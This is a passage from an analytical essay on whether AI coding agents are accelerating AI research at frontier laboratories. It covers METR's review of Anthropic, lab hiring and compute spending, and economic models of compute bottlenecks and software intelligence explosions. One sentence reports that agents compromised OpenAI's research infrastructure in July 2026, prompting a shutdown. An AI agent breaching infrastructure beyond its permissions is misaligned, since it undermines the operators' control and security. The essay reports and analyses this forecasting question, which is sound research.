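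Outsiders can't judge how well METR's data support these conclusions. METR explains that Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and thezvi reports that the company's redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research, and that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis.

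McCandlish wants to protect the details that would show how a laboratory gets more progress out of its compute. His argument is reasonable, but keeping those details private means everyone else has to rely on METR's judgement.

### A recent change

Sceptics had good reasons for doubt earlier in the year. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought in spring 2026 that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to greatly accelerate progress. Tom's Hardware objected that Anthropic had not separated the gains due to AI from those due to more compute, more data and human research.

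Anthropic's released models also gave mixed evidence of acceleration. By Anthropic's own analysis, Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the old trend on the capabilities index, equal to about five months of progress at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above the trend. Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview, so its score doesn't show that progress at the frontier had slowed, but one model well above the trend is weak evidence of a lasting change. Thezvi argues that the acceleration is clear only when the analysis includes the newer models that Anthropic has kept internal.

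The laboratories' figures suggest that heavy use of agents is too recent to have had its full effect. Until June 2026, agents at OpenAI ran for fewer total hours than people worked. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, describes a company chart in which the median researcher's daily spending was near zero in February, about $50 in April and $150 in June, then rose steeply from late July to about $600. Willison guesses that researchers had gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

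Research from that summer would reach users only after further tests and a long final training run, so models from early 2026 are a poor test of what agents contributed in August. The timing is also a reason for caution about METR's result, because the faster pace at Anthropic began in October 2025, before most of the rise in agent use at OpenAI. Anthropic may have adopted agents earlier, since its code per engineer was already rising in 2025. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution grew later.

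If the laboratories are right, benchmark scores should keep rising at the faster rate in 2027 even if training compute grows no faster than before. A return to the old rate would suggest that the agents had mostly produced more work without much more progress, or that the gains of 2025 and 2026 came from a few one-time improvements.

### Measures that would show acceleration

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose metrics that companies, governments and outside researchers could track, and argue that these metrics work best in combination. For example, a laboratory that hires fewer researchers may have automated their work or run short of money. If its models also kept improving as fast as before, automation would be the more likely explanation.

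One proposed measure is how researchers divide their time, because under Amdahl's law the share spent on coding limits how much faster coding can speed up a project. If coding fell from 40% of a project's time to 10% while the share spent waiting for chips grew, further speedups in coding would save little time. Another measure is how a company divides its compute, which would show whether coding agents leave less for experiments. A third is capital's share of R&D spending, which is the portion that goes to things like chips rather than salaries. It should rise if agents replace labour, but it would also rise if chips became more expensive.

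In its review of the February risk report, METR recommended tracking both algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs. Algorithmic efficiency reflects the pace of progress more closely than lines of code or hours of agent time do. A laboratory can measure it more precisely than outsiders can because it knows how much compute each of its models needed.

None of this would separate the effect of agents from that of more chips unless laboratories also reported how much experimental compute their results took. OpenAI could start by publishing its count of experiments alongside the chip-hours they used. The number of experiments per chip-hour would be misleading, because agents that run thousands of tiny tests would raise it without discovering much. A better measure would be the number of improvements that went into a final training run, divided by all the compute used to search for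 them.

Laboratories are unlikely to publish such numbers where competitors can read them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of them in confidence, including how compute is divided and what share of spending goes to capital, and possibly combine them into industry-wide totals. Totals would protect each company's methods, but they could also hide that one laboratory had doubled its pace when several others had not.

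## Whether routine engineering is already cheap in leading laboratories

Without such numbers, outsiders can still learn something from how laboratories spend their money. A company choosing between engineers and chips will spend more on whichever it expects to help its research more. Some sceptics infer that automated coding can't speed up AI development much, because a laboratory short of programmers would have hired more long ago.

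### The hiring argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- Leading laboratories are rich enough to hire many more engineers.
- Enough competent engineers would take the jobs.
- If more routine engineering sped up research a lot, laboratories would already have hired people to do it.
- So AI systems that do routine engineering cheaply will add little.

Routine engineering means work such as writing code for an experiment someone else designed, fixing ordinary bugs and watching runs for crashes.

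Laboratories can afford to hire more engineers, although most of their money comes from investors. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI expected revenue of $3.7 billion and a loss of $5 billion in 2024. According to Epoch AI, the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026 is roughly triple its compute budget for 2025. A thousand more engineers at $1 million a year each would cost $1 billion, or 2% of the 2026 commitment.

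The number of suitable engineers is harder to estimate. Plenty of programmers can write a script for a small experiment, but far fewer can safely change the software that runs training on thousands of chips. Laboratories also get some help for free, because academics and open-source developers test many ideas and publish the results. This outside work supports the sceptics, since paying more people to run similar small tests may add little.

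Most of the disagreement is about whether laboratories would already have hired the people they needed. That depends on how much one more engineer adds to a laboratory's research, which economists call the engineer's marginal product.

### What spending reveals

If a laboratory believes that another $1 million spent on engineering would raise its research output by 0.2%, and that the same amount spent on chips would raise it by 0.1%, it should move money from chips to engineers. As it does so, each new engineer adds a little less than the one before, because colleagues are already doing the most useful jobs, and each chip it gives up reduces output by a little more. The laboratory should stop when an extra dollar would raise output by the same amount whether spent on engineers or chips.

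At that point, the sceptics are right that more engineering isn't worth more than it costs. But if the last engineer the laboratory hired costs $500,000 a year, her work still helps research about as much as renting 28 more H100s at $2 an hour would. The hiring argument therefore doesn't show what would happen if the cost of engineering fell by 90%.

The same reasoning gives a way to measure how much engineering matters. Cunningham and colleagues use a standard result from economics. If a company does its research as cheaply as possible, each input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input grows by 1%.

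If a laboratory spends 40% of its research budget on labour and 60% on compute, 1% more labour alone raises its research effort by 0.4%. Buying 1% more of both would raise its costs by 1% and its research effort by 1%, assuming that doubling both inputs doubles the effort. Each extra dollar brings the same gain whether it is spent on labour or compute, so labour, which receives 40% of the extra spending, accounts for 40% of the gain.

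If good ideas become harder to find, 10% more research effort may bring less than 10% more progress. The result also depends on how well the company's managers judge what engineers and chips add. If they are wrong, the company's spending shares reflect the mistake, and Cunningham and colleagues then treat those shares as evidence of what the company believes.

### OpenAI's salaries and compute in 2024

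OpenAI projected $700 million for salaries in 2024, according to company documents cited in TheWrap's *Four Truths About OpenAI’s Wild Financial Position*. The investor documents behind Epoch AI's estimate put research compute at $1 billion. By this rough calculation, labour accounts for 41% of the combined $1.7 billion.

Suppose that a third of the spending on labour pays for routine coding. The third is only an illustration, since OpenAI hasn't published a figure. Routine coding then makes up 13.7% of research spending. If that share stays constant, twice as much coding multiplies research effort by

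2^0.137 = 1.10

Doubling the amount of routine coding would increase research effort by 10%, and ten times as much coding would increase it by 37%. Doubling research effort through routine coding alone would take about 156 times as much coding. The estimates for these larger increases in coding are less reliable, because coding may matter less as a laboratory gets more of it.

The salary and compute figures are also doubtful. NDTV reports that OpenAI planned to spend $1.5 billion on salaries for 1,500 employees in 2024, more than twice TheWrap's figure. Both figures appear to cover all staff, including sales and administration, so they overstate what OpenAI spent on research labour. But they may also leave out pay in shares, which would make them understate labour costs. Fortune says the forecast loss excluded pay in shares, and Siegler quotes a report in The Information that such pay was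 one of OpenAI's biggest expenses.

The $1 billion for research compute is probably too low, since OpenAI spread that cost over several years and counted training compute separately. Epoch AI notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how it distinguishes training from research. The table therefore also uses $2 billion, Epoch AI's estimate of research compute for 2024 alone, and $4.5 billion, which covers all R&D compute except the final training runs.

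| Salaries | Research compute | Labour's share | Routine coding's share | Gain from twice the coding | Gain from ten times the coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.7 billion | $1 billion | 41% | 13.7% | 10% | 37% |
| $0.7 billion | $2 billion | 26% | 8.6% | 6% | 22% |
| $0.7 billion | $4.5 billion | 13% | 4.5% | 3% | 11% |
| $1.5 billion | $1 billion | 60% | 20% | 15% | 58% |
| $1.5 billion | $4.5 billion | 25% | 8.3% | 6% | 21% |

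Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2024 estimate by Cottier and colleagues that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If routine coding accounted for a third of that share, doubling the amount of routine coding would raise research effort by about 8%.

Even in the most favourable row, research effort falls well short of doubling. The third row's compute figure seems the most accurate, because most of what OpenAI called training compute didn't go into a released model. But its salary figure may leave out pay in shares, so the true gain from twice as much coding could well be nearer 6% than 3%.

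The prices may also be misleading because OpenAI got its computing power from Microsoft, its largest investor, and may not have paid what another customer would. The split between compute and labour spending is two years old, and OpenAI's compute budget has grown more than sevenfold since 2024. But labour's share may not have changed much. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that staff numbers at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, which would multiply staff by four to nine over two years.

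### What a laboratory can't get by hiring

Cost shares measure the value of an input only if a company can buy as much of it as it wants at the going price. Laboratories may not be able to do this with engineers. Recruiting takes months, and experienced staff have to stop their own work to train newcomers. Coordination also becomes harder as a team grows, because the number of pairs who may need to talk rises from 45 in a team of ten to 4,950 in a team of 100. If these problems stop a laboratory from hiring, another engineer who arrived fully trained would be worth more than her salary, and labour's share of spending would understate what she adds.

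Agents avoid some of these problems. A laboratory can start a thousand copies in a minute and shut them down when the work is finished. But someone still has to give them tasks and check the results, and people at OpenAI had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. This work falls on the researchers whose time is already scarce.

Secrecy is another reason to keep a team small, because anyone who knows how a laboratory trains its models can take that knowledge to a competitor. Using agents instead of people reduces this risk but creates other security problems. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. The compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work to the restrictions.

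The sceptics' argument is weaker on speed. Suppose a project has 20 rounds, each with a day of coding followed by a day of running the experiment, for a total of 40 days. A second engineer can't shorten it much, because nobody knows what to write for the next round until the last result is in. An agent that does each eight-hour day of coding in an hour would shorten the project to 22.5 days. Hiring more engineers could not have done that, so past hiring decisions are weak evidence of what such speed is worth.

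But the faster project runs the same 20 experiments in a little over half the time, so it needs almost twice as many chip-hours per day. A laboratory with idle chips can use them. If all its chips are busy, it can speed up this project only by delaying another. That still helps with an urgent question, but it does much less for the laboratory's research as a whole.

Cheap engineering also makes new work worthwhile. Suppose small improvements to a laboratory's tools cost $2,000 each in engineers' time, and the laboratory makes the 1,000 improvements that are worth at least that much. If agents cut the cost to $20, it might make 3,000 more, worth $500 each on average. The number of improvements would quadruple, but their total value would rise by at most 75%, because the first 1,000 were worth at least $2 million and the extra 3,000 are worth $1.5 million. Anthropic's 800 fixes, which nobody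 would have made by hand, are an example of this new work.

The laboratory also saves most of the $2 million it used to pay for the first 1,000 improvements, and could spend the savings on chips. In the first row of the table, routine coding costs about $233 million a year, enough to buy 23% more research compute. In the third row, the same money buys only about 5% more.

### Two to three times the staff every year

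Rapid hiring seems to be evidence against the sceptics, because a laboratory that already had all the engineers it could use wouldn't double or triple its staff in a year. But the growth figures cover all employees, and the companies were also building products and finding customers, so research teams may have grown more slowly.

The laboratories' compute was growing too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. With three times as many chips, a laboratory has more experiments to prepare and more runs to watch, so it needs more engineers even if it had enough before. We would expect a company that wants both engineers and compute to increase them at about the same rate, so hiring at that rate doesn't show which of them limits research.

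Fast growth also weakens the claim that hiring is too slow or too risky to meet demand. A company that triples its staff in a year can recruit, train and trust many new people. It may have wanted to grow faster, but outsiders can't tell without knowing how many jobs stayed empty and how long new engineers took to become useful.

The hiring argument is therefore fairly convincing about adding more ordinary engineers, but much weaker about engineers who work ten times as fast, because no laboratory has ever been able to hire them.

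### What pay says about taste

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to recruit a small number of AI researchers with packages that press reports put at $100 million or more over several years. Spread over four years, $100 million would be $25 million a year. OpenAI's $700 million in salaries, divided among the 1,500 employees in NDTV's report, comes to about $470,000 each, so one such researcher would cost as much as about 50 people at OpenAI's average salary.

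If laboratories mainly lacked people to write code, Meta would have done better to hire 50 engineers. Its offers suggest that it thought a few people had something that a large team of ordinary engineers could not replace. Research taste is an obvious candidate, and it becomes more valuable as a laboratory's compute budget grows. If a laboratory spends $4.5 billion a year on experiments and a researcher's advice raises the share that succeed from 10% to 10.06%, her advice is worth as much as $27 million of extra compute, which is more than her pay.

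But a company may offer that much for other reasons. A researcher from a competitor knows which methods worked there and which failed, and her arrival may persuade others to join. Some of the best-paid people may also be exceptional engineers. An engineer who makes all of the laboratory's experiments run 1% faster saves about $45 million a year, even if she doesn't choose any of the research questions.

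Pay also reflects how rare a skill is, not how much research depends on it. Laboratories can't train models without routine code, but many people can write it, so laboratories don't have to pay $25 million a year for it. High pay for a few researchers is good evidence that their skills are scarce and weaker evidence that those skills are mostly taste, but it doesn't show that ordinary engineering adds little.

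### Agents and experiments share the same chips

A laboratory pays its engineers in money and shares, while agents mainly use compute. Over a year or more, the difference may be small, because money spent on salaries could also have rented chips. Laboratories can sometimes get more chips from other companies; Epoch AI mentions that SpaceX rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. But a laboratory that can't get more chips this month has to take them from other work to run more agents, whereas hiring an engineer doesn't directly reduce the number of experiments it can run.

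The number of chips agents need depends on how much they write. Suppose a researcher directs 50 agents, each of which writes 70 tokens (short pieces of text) a second for a quarter of the time and waits for experiments the rest. Together they write about 28 billion tokens a year. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announced a family of models released in July, lists the strongest model, Sol, at $30 per million output tokens. At that price, the agents cost about $830,000 a year, not counting the text they read. Renting 50 H100s, one for each agent, costs about $880,000 a year.

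If each agent uses one chip for its experiments, its writing takes about as much compute as the experiments do. At 100 chips per agent, the writing takes about 1% as much. Agents that tune small programs may therefore use a large share of their compute for writing, while agents that test pre-training methods use almost all of theirs for experiments.

The median OpenAI researcher's agents used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices. Those prices include a profit margin, which was roughly half the price in 2024, according to Epoch AI's figures. If the margin is still that large and a chip still costs $2 an hour, $600 of inference a day is equivalent to six H100s running around the clock. The usage of a researcher in the top tenth, more than $7,000 a day, would be equivalent to over 70 H100s. Those chips could have run several small experiments every day for each researcher.

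Agents are worth this compute if they improve the remaining experiments enough to make up for the lost ones. A laboratory that moves 10% of its experimental compute to agents can run 90 experiments for every 100 it ran before, so each one has to be worth about 11% more to break even. Agents might manage that by making the code faster or preventing failed runs. If they take 30% of the compute, each remaining experiment has to be worth 43% more, which is much harder to achieve with routine engineering alone.

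OpenAI's coding agents use a much larger share of its research compute than they did at the start of 2026, which suggests that OpenAI thinks the agents are worth the experiments they displace. By the sceptics' own logic, a company that gives up experiments to run agents must expect the agents to add at least as much. But the people who start the agents may not be the ones who decide how to divide the chips, and they have little reason to save compute if nobody charges them for it.

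In the six months before July 2026, coding inference's share of research compute rose 100-fold, while the number of tokens that agents produced or read inside OpenAI rose only about 22-fold. The difference may be because newer models need more compute per token, or because the token figure includes teams such as sales and marketing, where use may have grown more slowly than in research.

Smaller models could reduce the competition for chips. OpenAI sells Terra, a smaller model in the same family as Sol, at half the price. On the company's test of research debugging, Terra scored 67.8% and Sol 68.3%. The gap was larger for writing kernels, where Terra scored 49.2% and Sol 61.1%. If prices roughly follow the compute that each model needs, a laboratory could give much of its debugging to Terra with very little loss in performance. However, Terra might need more tokens for the same task, which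 would reduce the compute saved.

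## Models of how limited compute caps the gain from more labour

The estimates from OpenAI's spending are less reliable for large increases in coding, because extra code adds less and less when a laboratory gets no more chips. Economists have a standard formula for this problem, and much of the disagreement about AI speeding up AI research is over the value of one number in it.

### The formula

research effort = [a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

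K is the compute available for experiments, and L is labour from people or AI agents. Both are measured relative to today, so K = L = 1 gives an effort of 1. The weight a shows how much research depends on compute at today's mix of compute and labour. If a is 0.5, adding 1% more compute helps as much as adding 1% more labour. The parameter ρ (rho) describes how well labour and compute can replace each other.

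The elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ), measures how much a company changes its mix of inputs when their relative prices change. If engineers become 10% more expensive relative to chips and the elasticity is 0.7, the company will use about 7% more chips per engineer. When the elasticity is below 1, ρ is negative and the scarcer input limits the result. When it is exactly 1, ρ is 0 and the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a), the version used for the OpenAI estimates. More labour then always helps, but each addition helps less than the one before.

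The table shows research effort when compute stays fixed and a is 0.5.

| ρ | Elasticity | Labour ×2 | Labour ×4 | Labour ×10 | Labour ×100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 10 | no cap |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The value of ρ hardly matters for a laboratory that doubles its labour. With 100 times the labour, the gain is 10-fold if ρ is 0 but just under 2-fold if ρ is −1. Doubling research effort takes four times the labour if ρ is 0, about 4.5 times at −0.2 and 5.2 times at −0.4, and is impossible at −1 however much labour is added.

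Amdahl's law implies that instant coding raises researchers' output by a factor of 1.67 if coding used to take 40% of their time. With fixed compute, research effort then rises by 29% if ρ is 0 and by 25% if ρ is −1, so the value of ρ matters little if automated coding raises output by only this much.

The weight a deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the cap depends heavily on it. The cap equals a^(1/ρ), which is 32 when a is 0.5 and ρ is −0.2. If laboratories spend sensibly, a should be close to compute's share of their research spending, which the estimates for OpenAI put between 40% and 87%. With ρ still at −0.2, the cap is almost 100 if a is 0.40 and about 2 if a is 0.87.

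### The case for a low cap

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu describe the worry that if research needs both labour and compute, and neither replaces the other well, AI systems that multiply the labour will run short of compute and the acceleration will fade. Their estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute give opposite answers depending on how they count compute.

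Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued for a bottleneck without such measurements in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They noted that, among the software fields they had looked at, AI had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, both at three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't show how far labour could make up for a lack of experiments.

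Erdil and Barnett therefore used Oberfield and Raval's (2014) estimate of the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which was 0.7. Erdil and Barnett wrote that this was already low enough to stop a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep improving their own algorithms on a fixed stock of chips, before efficiency had risen tenfold, but they didn't show the calculation. An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which caps research effort at roughly six times today's level if a is 0.5.

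A cap of six would rule out a runaway process, but automated coding could still double the pace of research if agents can raise total labour about fivefold.

Erdil and Barnett also argued that software libraries and, more recently, AI tools had automated much of the programming that research needs, yet science had sped up only marginally. This was a fair point in early 2025, when METR's trial found that AI tools slowed experienced developers down. It is weaker now that METR thinks Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. But Anthropic's compute also grew, so its experience doesn't show what agents would achieve with a fixed number of chips.

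Anthropic's figures do not determine ρ either. The fourfold gain in productivity that its staff reported gives an effort between 1.6 and 2.0 in the formula, depending on ρ, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the change in pace includes all of those values.

Erdil and Barnett say their evidence is low quality and accept that the elasticity in AI research might be 1 or more. They treat a software-only singularity as unlikely by default, a weaker claim than the single estimate from manufacturing suggests.

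### Davidson's replies

Tom Davidson responded to this argument in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). The economic estimates of ρ he had heard of range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies caps between about 2 and about 100. He thinks AI research is probably less constrained than these estimates imply.

Davidson's most general reason is that evidence from other industries may not apply to AI development. Economists typically estimate ρ from data in which the amount of labour per machine varies only about twofold, whereas full automation could multiply a laboratory's labour by thousands. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Studies over longer periods tend to find a higher ρ, perhaps because companies need time to adapt their ways of working to a new mix of inputs. Davidson suggests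 that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

These are good reasons to distrust the borrowed numbers, but they don't show what the right number is. The point about extrapolation also matters less for coding, because if agents multiply labour by two to four, a laboratory isn't far outside the range that economists have studied. And laboratories may not be able to reorganise quickly until AI systems can run them.

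Davidson next replies that a laboratory with abundant labour could run smaller experiments. If a test at a tenth of the size is almost as informative, the same chips can run ten tests instead of one. But someone still has to know which results will hold at a larger scale.

Researchers could also get more from limited compute by designing each experiment more carefully and stopping it as soon as the answer is clear. If a laboratory runs 100 ten-day experiments and 60 are visibly failing by the third day, stopping those 60 at that point saves 420 of the 1,000 days of chip use, enough to run about 72% more experiments of the same kind. The true gain would be smaller, because some ideas start badly and recover. Agents that monitor runs around the clock can already do part of this work, but designing a more informative experiment takes research taste.

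Some improvements need few large experiments. Davidson mentions scaffolds and "data flywheels", in which using a model produces material for further training. A laboratory short of chips could concentrate on whichever route needs the least compute. He calls this a "strongest link" view, because progress continues as long as one route still works. Making code faster is another such route, but only until programs approach the limits of the hardware.

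Davidson also questions whether compute is the right input to count, rather than the number of experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The number of experiments would then keep growing even if no new chips arrived.

A sceptic can answer that only tests close in size to the final training run matter, for example those that use at least 1% as much compute. If the final run takes a tenth of a laboratory's R&D compute, the rest is enough for at most 900 such tests. Better algorithms don't raise that number, because the laboratory will use them to train a better model on the same chips. Davidson replies that the number of these large tests the world's chips could run has fallen over the past ten years, because final runs grew faster than the total stock of AI chips, yet progress did not slow down. This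 is a strong argument against the claim that only large tests matter, but a weaker one against the claim that they are one of several things a laboratory needs, because labour and smaller tests grew enormously over the same decade and could have made up for the loss.

Davidson estimates that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. He bases this on how much faster he thinks algorithms would improve if trillions of superintelligent researchers arrived today. He thinks a maximum below 10 times the current pace is implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. This is a judgement about a situation nobody has observed, and Davidson grants that a sceptic could accept a low maximum.

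He also says that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. Under the formula, though, the results differ noticeably much earlier. With 1,000 times the labour, effort is 10 times today's level at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times at ρ = 0. The difference is slight, as he says, for the smaller gains that automated coding might bring.

Despite his replies, he gives only a 10% to 40% chance that software alone will deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute within a year.

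### A laboratory with slower staff

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland tried to estimate the value of extra labour by imagining a loss of labour. They compared three hypothetical companies with the same total compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
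| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a frontier laboratory | Like today's laboratories after rapid hiring | Like the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one ordinary year of work by AI researchers who are 50 times as fast as people. SlowCorp's week represents the same year of work by people who are 50 times slower than normal.

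Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's entire output in a tenth of a year or less. They think the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so they expect it to speed up progress at least tenfold, with a best guess of 20. Allowing for the difficulty of coordinating a huge staff, they estimate that going from 800 to 4,000 researchers and going from 4,000 to 200,000 would each roughly triple useful labour.

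The argument depends on losses and gains being symmetrical, which in the formula is true only when ρ is 0. In that case, cutting labour to a tenth reduces effort by a factor of 3.2, and multiplying labour by ten raises effort by the same factor. When ρ is −1, the loss is a factor of 5.5 and the gain only 1.8. Someone who believes that compute is a severe limit can therefore agree that SlowCorp would be slowed severely and still expect AutomatedCorp to gain little.

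Greenblatt and Lifland illustrate this objection with a wheat farmer who would lose most of her crop if she lost 99% of her water, but would hardly grow more with a hundred times as much. They doubt that laboratories are in the farmer's position. They argue that companies can't balance their inputs properly, because no salary will buy an employee who thinks 50 times as fast. They also see no reason why more ability would stop helping at the level of today's human researchers. Imaginary aliens who thought 50 times more slowly than people could have used the same reasoning to conclude that researchers as fast as people would hardly help them.

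For coding alone, the symmetry fails. In the earlier example of a 100-day project with 40 days of coding, coding ten times faster gave a speed-up of only 1.56, but coding ten times more slowly would make the project take 4.6 times as long. The harm a laboratory would suffer from slower coding is therefore very little guide to what it would gain from coding faster than it does now.

It is also hard to judge intuitively how SlowCorp would perform. It has 625,000 chips per researcher but too little time to complete a normal pre-training run, so its staff would hardly know how to use the hardware. One critic in an online discussion argued that laboratories have built their methods around the present ratio of people to chips. A company that had always had slow staff would have automated its searches for good settings long ago and would lose less than SlowCorp seems to. Nobody knows how much less,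 so the thought experiment is hard to use for numerical estimates. Another objection was that a thousand AI research groups might make the same 20 discoveries 50 times over.

### The history of compute growth

The history of the field is a better test of the formula than hypothetical companies are. Greenblatt and Lifland estimate that compute for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and 2025. Labour grew far less, perhaps a thousandfold. If neither compute nor labour can replace the other well, such uneven growth should have made one of them almost useless at some point.

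If labour and compute were equally valuable in 2025, a ρ of −0.4 implies that compute was so scarce in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have raised research effort by less than 2%. If they were equally valuable in 2012 instead, doubling the number of chips in 2025 would have raised research effort by less than 2%. The first result is hard to believe because a few people with good ideas changed the field in that period, and the second doesn't fit with laboratories spending billions of dollars on more chips.

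This is good evidence against the simplest version of the formula with a strongly negative ρ. With ρ = −0.1, the same calculation gives a believable labour share of about 28% in 2012.

However, the formula fits the history much better if K stands for the number of experiments near the size of the final run. That number has grown nowhere near seven orders of magnitude, because final runs grew too. A commenter on Greenblatt and Lifland's post makes this point and asks whether researchers could have invented tool use or reasoning models by experimenting only on models as small as GPT-2. Such models may be too weak to show whether the methods work.

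The reply in the same discussion is that a laboratory with very fast researchers could aim for a smaller final run. It might use 1,000 times less training compute, which would set it back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress at the usual rate. It could then run 1,000 times as many experiments near its new frontier. This would be worthwhile for a laboratory whose researchers make decades of progress in a year, but one that has only automated its coding would fall years behind its competitors.

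### Feedback on a fixed stock of chips

The formula has so far compared levels of effort at one moment. Over time, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI workers, who can find further improvements, but each improvement is harder to find than the last.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* considers which of these effects is stronger if AI does all the research and the number of chips stays constant. The answer depends on the returns to research, r, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research to date doubles. If r is 1.2, doubling that total multiplies efficiency by 2.3. The chips can then run 2.3 times as many AI workers, so the next doubling takes less time than the last, even though it requires twice as much research. Progress accelerates without limit in the model, though real systems would run into physical limits. If r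 is 0.8, doubling the total multiplies efficiency by only 1.7, and progress slows.

This version leaves out experiments. A variant from an online forum includes them and assumes that better algorithms also allow more useful experiments on the same compute. Its author objects that the substitution formula describes a single moment and can't settle what happens as improvements accumulate. If a twofold gain in efficiency doubles both the number of AI workers and the number of useful experiments, research effort doubles whatever the value of ρ, because the ratio between the two inputs hasn't changed. A shortage of chips then slows every step but doesn't have to end the acceleration. But if only experiments near the size of the final run are useful, their number stays the same and the cap applies again.

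Both versions need AI to do all the research. When agents only write code, improved algorithms give a laboratory more and cheaper coding, but the number of people who choose and interpret experiments stays the same.

### Estimates for full automation

Davidson and Thomas Houlden quantify the feedback in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They imagine AI that replaces each researcher at a company with 30 equally able systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They hold compute for experiments constant and assume an elasticity of substitution of 1, so there is no cap on the gain from more labour.

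In Davidson and Houlden's simple calculation, the 30 copies speed up software progress by a factor of only 2.8, because people or systems working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the speed by another 5.5, the square root of 30, for a combined factor of 15. After comparing this with surveys and other estimates, they settled on a range from 2 to 32 for the initial speed-up, with a median of 8.

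At this scale, the result depends heavily on ρ. With the same increase in labour, the factor of 15 drops to about 7.5 if ρ is −0.2, to 4.3 if it is −0.4 and to 2 if it is −1. Their wide range allows for some of this drop, but the simulation of what happens after the initial speed-up assumes an elasticity of 1.

The simulation gives a chance of about 60% that full automation would produce more than three years of recent AI progress in one year, and about 20% for more than ten years. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to growing compute, so software alone would need six years of software progress to match three years of overall progress. They have little confidence in the exact figures because several inputs are guesses.

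None of these results applies to automated coding alone. Davidson and Houlden quote two estimates from AI 2027, a forecast of rapid AI development, that both account for limited compute. A "superhuman coder", which matches the best human programmers but has weaker research taste, would speed up progress by a factor of 5, and a superhuman researcher would do so by a factor of 417. Most of the difference comes from abilities other than coding.

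### Tasks that stay with people

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the period before full automation. It divides research into many tasks, some that AI can do and some that only people can do. AI progress increases both the share of tasks AI can do (capability) and the amount of work the same chips get done on tasks AI already does (efficiency).

An explosion requires both AI efficiency and AI capability to improve fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If only efficiency improves, AI completes its tasks with ever fewer resources, but the tasks people still do limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

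To test whether efficiency and capability improve fast enough for an explosion, Tadepalli compares the growth of each with the growth of research staff. Efficiency has recently improved about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at frontier laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the ratio is 1.07, barely above the required value of 1. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. In this calculation, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work, and the ratio for capability is 3.45, well above 1.

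Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations that vary the inputs within the range of published evidence. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The capability figure may be too optimistic, because the model assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon. A researcher may choose the next experiment in ten minutes, but agents that can complete hours-long programming tasks still choose badly. The model also leaves out experimental compute, as Tadepalli stresses, so its results can't show whether a shortage of chips would prevent an explosion.

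It is still useful for automated coding, because it gives a cap on what people can achieve when AI does part of their work at no cost. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then

highest possible labour = today's labour / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

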